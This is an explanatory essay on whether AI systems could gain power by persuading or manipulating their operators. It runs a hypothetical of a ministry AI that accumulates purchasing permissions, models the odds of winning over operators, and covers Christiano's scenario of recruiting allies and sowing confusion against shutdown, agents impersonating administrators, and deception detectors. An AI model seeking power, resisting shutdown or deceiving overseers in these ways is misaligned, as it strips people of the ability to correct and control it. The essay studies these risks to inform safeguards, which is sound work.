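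Two of these cases involved attachment to a system with no apparent goal. In the three where the system did pursue a goal, nobody was attached to it; Demir, for example, had never heard of the accounts he was arguing with. None of the cases involved an AI that used a year of goodwill to pursue a goal, as in the story of the security manager. That combination would probably be harder for people to resist. The cases do show that attachment and the pursuit of a goal can occur separately in systems far short of superintelligence.

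None of the systems gained lasting power. GPT-4 got one puzzle solved, and Mythos 5 created accounts that GitHub later helped remove. GPT-4o came closest, because its users made OpenAI reverse a decision to retire it. But OpenAI could still retire the model at any time, and did so six months later.

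## Whether persuading operators is enough to gain power

To gain power by persuading its operators, an AI would have to change someone's mind, get that person to act, and turn the act into power that other people can't take back. The persuasion experiments measured whether people changed their minds or took a few small actions, such as signing a petition, but none tested whether an AI could keep any power it gained.

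### An adviser that asks for a little at a time

Suppose a health ministry uses an AI to advise on buying supplies for its hospitals. The AI can read past orders and write recommendations, and the head of purchasing decides what to do with them. The AI wants to run the purchasing itself. In March it tells her, correctly, that it could predict shortages better if it could see what each hospital has in stock.

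She is convinced, but that alone gives the AI nothing. She still has to request the data link, the hospitals have to agree to it, and if she has a busy month she may never send the request. The AI can make this less likely by filling in the form for her to sign, and by April it has the stock figures.

In June the AI asks its operator to let it place orders under £1,000 without her signature, and in September she raises the limit to £50,000. Shortages fall, and the AI hasn't lied to her or flattered her. But it has gained only access, not power, because she could still cancel all of this in an afternoon.

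A year later, cancelling is much harder, even though everything the head of purchasing approved looked small. The four clerks who placed the orders have moved to other jobs, and the suppliers have rebuilt their own systems to work with the AI's. The minister could order the AI switched off, but the hospitals would run short of dressings for a month, so no minister does.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) explains that such lock-in happens because money already spent, settled routines and the need for everyone to use the same thing often make a choice hard to reverse, even if it was never the best option. One of his examples is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of one standard. After that, nobody had to keep persuading the railway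 companies to use it, because changing back would have meant moving the track.

The adviser's power is still narrow. A determined ministry could hire new clerks and replace the AI over a year or two. The AI would need power over people outside the purchasing department too in order to control whether anyone shut it down or retrained it.

Asking for a little at a time also has a drawback, because the AI has to succeed more often. If it needs ten permissions and has a 90 per cent chance of getting each, it has only a 35 per cent chance of getting them all. If it can ask once more after each refusal, with the same chance again, its chance of getting all ten rises to 90 per cent. Real requests would affect one another. A good winter would make the next request easier, while one lost shipment of insulin might lead the operators to refuse all the remaining requests.

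### How many people have to agree

The AI's chances also depend on how many operators can give it what it wants, and on whether they can do so alone. Suppose any one of 100 operators can grant it access alone, and it has a 1 per cent chance of persuading each, independently of the rest. The chance that all 100 refuse is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. So the AI has about a 63 per cent chance of persuading at least one, even though any particular operator would almost certainly refuse.

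Now suppose the company puts the same 100 people in 50 pairs and requires both members of a pair to agree. The chance of winning over a given pair is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, so the chance of winning over at least one of the 50 pairs is about half a per cent.

| Who has to agree | AI's chance of getting access |
|---|---|
| Any one of 100 operators | 63% |
| Any one of 300 operators | 95% |
| Both members of any one of 50 pairs, deciding independently | 0.5% |
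| Both members of any one of 50 pairs, if the second follows the first half the time | 22% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured an AI's chance of persuading an operator, and that chance would vary with the person and the request.

Requiring a second signature cuts the risk more than a hundredfold, but only if the second person decides independently. In the last row, an AI that has won over the first person has a 50 per cent chance of winning over the second, instead of 1 per cent. That may well be realistic if everyone consults the same system. For example, the head of purchasing might ask the AI whether to raise its spending limit, and the finance officer who has to countersign might ask the same AI to summarise her request. He may think he is checking her judgement when both are relying on the AI's. If he always followed her, the 50 pairs would protect the company no better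 than 50 people who could each grant access alone, and the AI's chance of success would be about 39 per cent.

Reliance on one system doesn't always help the AI, though. Its 63 per cent chance of persuading at least one operator depends on having 100 separate chances. If all 100 operators read the same message and reacted the same way, it would have only a single 1 per cent chance. Shared reliance is more dangerous where several people have to agree, which organisations tend to require for the permissions that worry them most.

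### Christiano's argument about allies and confusion

An AI that failed to get every signature might still stop its opponents from acting together. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, made this argument on 10 November 2026, the second night of the annual Hinton Lectures, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* gives the evening's title as "Staying in control of self-improving AI".

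In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the expert as saying that an AI working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government then took dramatic action to shut the AI down, the AI could create confusion, so that a person on the street wouldn't know whether the AI had caused the problem or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI.

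In the ministry example, the hospital managers who fear shortages are possible allies for the AI. The finance ministry likes the savings, while the health minister wants her authority back. The AI could send each of them accurate documents that support their side. When the health minister orders a shutdown, the opposition says she is hiding a purchasing scandal. The AI benefits as long as these people distrust one another more than they distrust it, and none of them has to like it or believe anything false.

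This takes less persuasion than Hinton's off-switch example, because the AI only has to keep enough people arguing about shutting it down, rather than convince the person in charge that doing so is wrong. Their doubts might also be quite reasonable, since governments and companies do abuse technology, and voters can't test a minister's motives the way the student in the GitHub incident tested the code.

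But confusion could also work against the AI, because officials who can't tell whether the AI or a rival agency is to blame may switch off the AI to be safe. Delay also helps the AI only if it can use the time. Christiano expects it could do a great deal. In another of the lectures, he described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, which is less time than many governments take to hold an inquiry.

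Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AIs "call the shots" and nobody could stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him saying that even Donald Trump would be as ineffective against them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk of takeover within three years at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. Two months earlier, in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he had estimated a 15 per cent risk of losing control over the same period, but that figure allowed for a possible slowdown by developers or governments.

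Both estimates cover more than persuasion. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario from an interview with Christiano. A group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company, copies itself outside it, uses billions of copies to take over the internet's infrastructure, and then overthrows the government. Most of that sounds like hacking. Linch gives persuasion a larger role, calling superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. The two accounts are compatible, because an AI good at both could use persuasion to slow down the people who might have stopped the hacking.

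### Why persuasion might not be enough

The opposing case relies more on how organisations work than on operators being strong-minded. Even if the head of purchasing admires the AI, she can't give it control of the ministry's budget, because she doesn't control the budget herself. The finance ministry sets it, parliament votes on it, and auditors check how she spends it. To gain control of the budget, the AI would have to persuade people with different jobs, different information and often a grudge against her department.

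Some of those people gain by catching it. A supplier that loses a contract will want to know why, and a rival AI company would be eager to publish the answer. Even a small chance of exposure greatly reduces the AI's chance of success. Suppose it approaches the 100 operators one at a time, and each one who refuses has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the attempt and ending the campaign. Its chance of success falls from 63 per cent to about 17 per cent. It could avoid this by approaching everyone at once, but the operators would probably tell one another about the odd request.

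But noticing a problem doesn't help much if the people who notice it keep quiet. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some posed as one of its administrators by replacing a Latin letter in the username with an almost identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before anyone announced it. A company that finds its own AI misbehaving has commercial reasons to say nothing, and a rival may never see the evidence.

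People can also change their minds. The AIs that out-argued professional canvassers lost most of their effect on opinions within ten months. If the head of purchasing stops trusting her adviser, she can cut its spending limit, and her successor may never have trusted it. This protects the ministry only while somebody can still reverse what she did. Once the clerks have gone, the AI will keep placing the orders even if she regrets her decision.

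So the disagreement is partly about speed. Audits, elections and second thoughts take months or years, which is fast enough to deal with an adviser that gains a little access each quarter but would be too slow for the kind of AI Christiano describes. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice problems and respond properly. He also thinks security at AI companies is so weak that delaying a dangerous system might only give someone time to steal it, so even a government that noticed the danger in time could be reluctant to stop.

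### Power that people hand over willingly

The health ministry's AI was trying to gain control, but the result would have been the same if it hadn't been. It gave good advice, and people followed it and reorganised their work around it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in roughly this way, without any AI scheming to take it.

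They start by observing that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse an order. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Politicians still make the decisions in name, but they ask an AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

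Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people can rely on one institution to protect them from another. If AI takes most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies' profits and pay everyone an income. But a government funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to keep them productive and content. One funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to, much like a state funded by oil. Its citizens would also depend on it for their income, which would leave them more exposed to the state even as it protected them from the economy.

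Christiano described a similar loss of control in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". AIs would then be doing nearly all the world's work, and people would have no other way to get it done. The AIs would oppose reversing the change and could stop anyone who tried.

Companies that build AI already delegate much of their work to it. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its codebase, up from low single figures in early 2025, and that AI leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development work. These operators are delegating to the kind of system they are supposed to control, probably because it does the work well. But writing code is not the same as deciding what to build, and the figures don't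 measure how hard it would be to reverse the delegation.

Ordinary users hand over some judgement as well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude, looking for ones that might distort a person's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Conversations with this potential became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than others. The study measured risk rather than actual harm, and few of these users were operators. The results do suggest that people may not complain while they are losing control, and may even rate the system more highly for it.

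Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the decline, above all people's anger. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to develop differently, so power lost in one might not be lost everywhere.

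His examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will win. He grants that the machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run police and surveillance to make revolts harder. Jedlička also expects some people to take AI's side. Workers and firms whose income depends on AI could form what he calls an "AI-loyalist" bloc. An AI of the kind Christiano describes would then hardly need to recruit allies, because these workers and firms would already be on its side.

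Of the routes to power considered here, willing delegation has the most evidence for its early stages, because they are already happening. There is much less evidence that delegation will become irreversible across a whole society. Delegation could also make manipulation easier, because by the time an AI's interests diverged from the ministry's, the ministry might have nobody who knew enough about purchasing to notice.

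### Evidence that would tell these views apart

These views differ mainly about what happens after someone has agreed. To test them, researchers could place AI advisers in similar offices for a year, with secret instructions for half of them to get as much access as they could, while the rest just did their jobs. If both groups ended up with the same permissions, good advice would be enough to explain why the offices granted them. If the advisers with secret instructions got much more access, their persuasion would matter.

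The researchers could also slip in some recommendations they knew were bad. Operators who delegate because the advice is good should start refusing when it gets worse. If the operators approved the bad recommendations as often as the good ones, they would no longer be judging the advice.

The 22 per cent in the table depends on how often a second person follows the first, which would be fairly easy to measure. Half the countersigners could get the AI's summary of a request, and the other half only the original documents. If both groups refused about equally often, joint approval would be nearly as strong as it appears.

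An organisation can only find out whether it can still take power back by trying. A ministry could withdraw its adviser's access for a week every year, without warning, and record who complained and how long it took to issue orders normally again. If that time stayed at two days, the result would support people who trust institutions, but if it grew to two months, it would support Kulveit and colleagues, even if nobody had manipulated anyone.

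Testing Christiano's argument would require a different exercise, in which officials from rival agencies have to agree on whether to shut down an AI that can talk to all of them. Researchers could compare how long the officials take with and without the AI's messages. A long deadlock would be a serious warning, but a quick decision would be only weak reassurance about a superintelligence, because the exercise would test only current systems.

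Settling the dispute between Jedlička and Kulveit will probably require evidence from real economies. If companies that keep people in charge of important decisions keep losing customers to companies that don't, despite strikes and new laws, the pressure to delegate is as strong as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If they stay competitive, or if voters force the other companies to keep people in charge too, the pressure is weaker than that.

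## Whether one remedy would work for both problems

If people can't easily take power back from an AI, they need to stop it from gaining that power unfairly. The same measures should prevent both manipulation and deception if the two are one problem.

There is a good case that one remedy would work for both problems, because much manipulation depends on concealment. The AI that wants its administrator to wait until Monday would probably do worse if it first told her that it was going to make her feel guilty. An AI that always disclosed its aims and methods couldn't pose as her director or pretend to be worried about her. Honesty is also easier to define than fair influence, and a company can often check a statement against its own records. A developer might therefore concentrate on honesty and expect that to prevent most manipulation as well.

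The case against a single remedy is that some influence works on people who know exactly what is happening. The daughter in Cohen's example sees through her mother's guilt trip and gives in anyway. People enjoy flattery they know is exaggerated, and someone who is fond of a chatbot may stay fond of it after reading how its makers trained it. The operator in the network example knows how the AI chose its test but still approves 30 unsafe plans out of 100.

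### Honesty training and lie detectors

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deception, reported an attempt to train secretive behaviour out of OpenAI's model o3. They gave it written rules against covert actions and trained it to reason about them before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. Part of the improvement may not be real, because the trained model was more likely to notice that it was being tested, which made it behave better. The tests also didn't measure guilt trips or flattery, so they can't show whether a model that has learned to be open also stops manipulating people.

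Lie detectors have improved too. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes one that reads the activity inside a language model. Set to raise false alarms in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught at least 95 per cent of the deceptive answers in tests. But later that year *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) found that existing detectors consistently missed some types of lie, especially those that couldn't be identified from the conversation alone. The claim that the hospital job is still running is a lie of that type. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the reminder about the administrator's last shutdown, because the AI believes what it is telling her.

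Requiring an AI to be honest prevents some manipulation. When Costello and colleagues restricted their AI to accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But an AI can still manipulate people without lying. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on user ratings, and it lied about bookings. Filtering its training data removed those lies but not the reward for avoiding a failed booking, so the chatbot discouraged people from booking instead. A developer who punishes lies without changing what the AI gains from them may teach it to get the same result with true statements.

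### Tests for manipulation

Developers can also look for manipulation directly, either by counting suspicious phrases in what an AI writes or by measuring how it affects people. Akbulut and colleagues do both, because they think manipulation wrongs people by undermining their reasoning even when it fails to change their minds. They found that an AI can use many more manipulative cues without becoming reliably more persuasive. Training a model to avoid all eight cues in their study might therefore change its style without much reducing its influence. The eight cues also don't cover presenting evidence selectively or befriending someone over a year.

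Measuring effects catches methods that nobody thought to list, but it also counts good advice. An AI that persuades most administrators to repair a real security hole would look more dangerous than one that persuades nobody. The results also may not carry over to other populations. Akbulut and colleagues compared India separately with Britain and the United States on 12 outcomes, and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons.

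People also disagree about what counts as manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had two team members label the tactics in 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. Their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against them, little better than chance. Fact-checkers make mistakes too, but they can check the log to see whether the hospital job finished at four o'clock, while people looking for manipulation have no such record of whether a remark was meant as sympathy or as pressure.

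### Warnings and labels

In the same work, Smith and colleagues ran the best test so far of disclosing an AI's aims and methods. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday matter, such as managing their money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments, and it could use 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. About half the participants saw only the conversation. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot might be manipulative. Tags under its replies then named the type of pressure, and participants could click a tag to see the exact phrase, how it might be influencing them and which hidden aim it served.

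People without warnings moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less.

This supports the view that manipulation loses most of its effect once people can see it. But the warnings revealed both the chatbot's aim and its tactics, so we can't tell which mattered. If telling people the aim would have worked just as well, most of the harm came from hiding it, and an AI that was honest about its goals might be fairly safe. If people also needed to be told about the flattery, honesty about goals would not be enough. An experiment that told some people only the aim and others only the tactics would directly test whether the two problems need different remedies.

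Knowing the AI's purpose made little difference to people in *Just the Facts*, but that AI had good evidence. Perhaps disclosure weakens bad arguments without weakening good ones. That would be ideal, but Smith and colleagues can't confirm it, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. A false warning about an honest adviser might have made people distrust it just as much, and an operator who ignored sound warnings from her AI could cause serious harm.

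The warnings also changed people's intention to follow the chatbot's advice only about three-fifths as much as they changed people's views on whether the chatbot was ethical. Smith and colleagues point to earlier research in which disclosing a conflict of interest backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. An administrator might feel similar pressure if refusing the AI seemed like accusing it of something.

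The biggest practical problem is that the warnings came from the chatbot's own plan. Before each reply, the chatbot had to write down its hidden aim and the tactic it would use, and the interface showed people this plan. A superintelligence that wanted to win over its operators would have no reason to write such a plan honestly, so these warnings depend on solving part of the deception problem first.

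Labels that say only that a message comes from an AI are easier to provide, but they protect against less. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans and told some of them that an AI was the author. Most believed the label, but the messages persuaded them just as well. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) describe labels on chatbots and faked media as a protection against deception. A label would have exposed Mythos 5's second account on GitHub, but it would do nothing about the plea to the administrator, who already knows she is talking to an AI.

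### Teaching people to resist

Psychologists have long tried to help people resist persuasion by warning them about a technique and showing them a weak example of it, a method called inoculation. Smith and colleagues cite a review in which inoculation had a modest effect of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. Much of the newer work measures whether people can recognise a technique. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation as YouTube advertisements, and viewers became about 5 per cent better at identifying the tactics. Better recognition should help against tricks that depend on people not noticing them, but it would help Cohen's daughter much less, since she already recognises what her mother is doing.

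What people do after recognising manipulation may matter more. In the conversations with warnings, people questioned the chatbot's claims about six times as often as its motives. Those who argued with its claims tended to move less towards its goal, while those who went along with it tended to move more. Accusing it of manipulation wasn't reliably linked to which way they moved. These are only correlations, and stubborn people may argue more anyway. But they suggest that an operator should ask for evidence instead of trying to work out the AI's motives.

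Training could also give her a habit that doesn't require her to spot a lie or a guilt trip. Suppose she never grants a delay that an AI requests in the last hour before a shutdown unless a colleague has independently checked the reason. The lie about the hospital job fails because the colleague looks at the log, and the guilt trip fails because her feelings no longer decide the matter. This comes closest to a single remedy for both problems, though it limits what influence can achieve without making the AI honest or fair. A genuine emergency may have to wait for the colleague, and the rule fails if he relies on the same AI.

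### How laws and companies draw the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by noticeably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Amendments in July 2026 added two bans to the article, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that they rolled back nothing already in force.

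The European Commission defines manipulative techniques as those that undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting their biases, weaknesses or situation, and deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information. Nobody has to intend either, since an AI may pick them up in training. The EU AI Act's ban can also apply when people notice the influence but can't resist it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) made a similar point about a draft of the law in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, arguing that secrecy is a useful but unreliable sign of manipulation.

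The Act distinguishes the two problems but covers both with one ban, which has a single harm requirement and a maximum fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The harm requirement makes the ban poorly suited to protecting operators. Delaying a shutdown from Friday to Monday probably harms nobody, so the ban would cover neither the guilt trip nor the lie. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and an operator who gradually loses control of an AI may suffer none of them until it is too late to regain control. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, when its operators are the main people it could manipulate.

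One of the Commission's examples does concern operators. In it, an AI learns to recognise a test, behaves well until the test ends, and then resumes what it was doing. The Commission counts this as a deceptive technique that may be illegal if significant harm is likely.

Little is known yet about how the ban works in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. According to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing them applied only from August 2026. Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibitions yet, partly because they lacked practical cases. But the Commission intends to keep monitoring AI companions and addictive design.

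The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code treats deception as one means of harmful manipulation, alongside persuasion and personalised targeting. It also covers the manipulation of people who make high-stakes decisions, a group that includes some operators. An AI that talked operators out of a shutdown could also come under loss of control.

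In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the levels of ability at which the company must take extra precautions. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The threshold mainly covers people using an AI to manipulate other people, and the framework deals separately with an AI that might undermine human control for its own ends. A model could therefore be well below the manipulation threshold and still be able to manipulate one tired administrator.

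In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most severe risks. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But it kept sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) as a subject for further research. The people who apply the framework would therefore still worry about a model that hid its abilities from OpenAI, but perhaps not about one that openly charmed them.

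Anthropic separates deception from manipulation most clearly. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. One rule forbids creating false impressions, whether by lying or by using true statements, selective emphasis or misleading hints. Another forbids manipulating people. Claude may influence them with evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

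The rule against deception would forbid the AI from describing only the nine sealed networks where an internet connection went well. The rule against manipulation would forbid it from making the administrator feel guilty about a fault that wasn't hers. The AI could break either rule without harming anyone. But writing a rule is easier than getting a model to follow it. Six months after Anthropic published the constitution, Mythos 5 invented a second reviewer to vouch for its malicious code.

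### Which influence is legitimate

A developer can't solve the problem by forbidding all influence, because an adviser that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. A rule has to allow good influence while forbidding bad, and the two aren't easy to separate within a single conversation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body.

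Anthropic's constitution suggests asking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If it wouldn't, something has probably gone wrong. This test catches false identities, hidden goals and most slanted evidence. It resembles Bělohrad's test of whether a manipulator could say openly what she is doing, and it has similar weaknesses. Blackmail passes, because it only works if the blackmailer discloses the threat. The network test that lets through 3/7 of unsafe plans also passes. An AI would fail if it waited for an operator to calm down before mentioning her mistake and tactfully didn't explain the delay, though most people would call that considerate. The constitution sensibly treats reluctance to disclose as a warning sign, not as a definition of manipulation.

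El-Sayed and colleagues look instead at whether the influence relies on facts and sound reasons, or exploits biases and misrepresents information. This test handles the fitness coach well. But an AI that wanted an internet connection so that it could copy itself would pass by truthfully citing its missing security patches. A tutor who tells a discouraged student that she is nearly there would also look suspect under this test, if the remark works by cheering her up.

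Another approach is to ask whether the person would accept the influence if she understood it. Franklin and colleagues' definition of an informed decision includes understanding the AI's influence. But influence can change what people are willing to accept. Many of GPT-4o's users would have approved of the warmth that made them so reluctant to lose it. A person might also object to influence that is legitimate. A manager who hates being contradicted might object to an honest warning that her plan was unsafe, but the AI should still give it.

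Judging influence by its results avoids these arguments about methods, but honest advice can turn out badly. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to it. The EU avoids punishing such advice by requiring a manipulative or deceptive technique as well as harm. Because it requires harm, the rule does not cover an AI that flatters the head of purchasing into raising its spending limit and then runs the hospitals' supplies very well.

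For operators, a company could use a narrower rule that doesn't require defining legitimate influence in general. The AI could argue freely about purchasing or network faults, but on its own shutdown, retraining or access it could only answer questions and report facts, in a log that several people read. That would rule out the guilt trip and the flattery without anyone having to prove they were manipulative. The AI could still report that stopping now would corrupt the hospital's records, but if the administrator misread the log, the AI couldn't press the point, and the hospital might lose its records.
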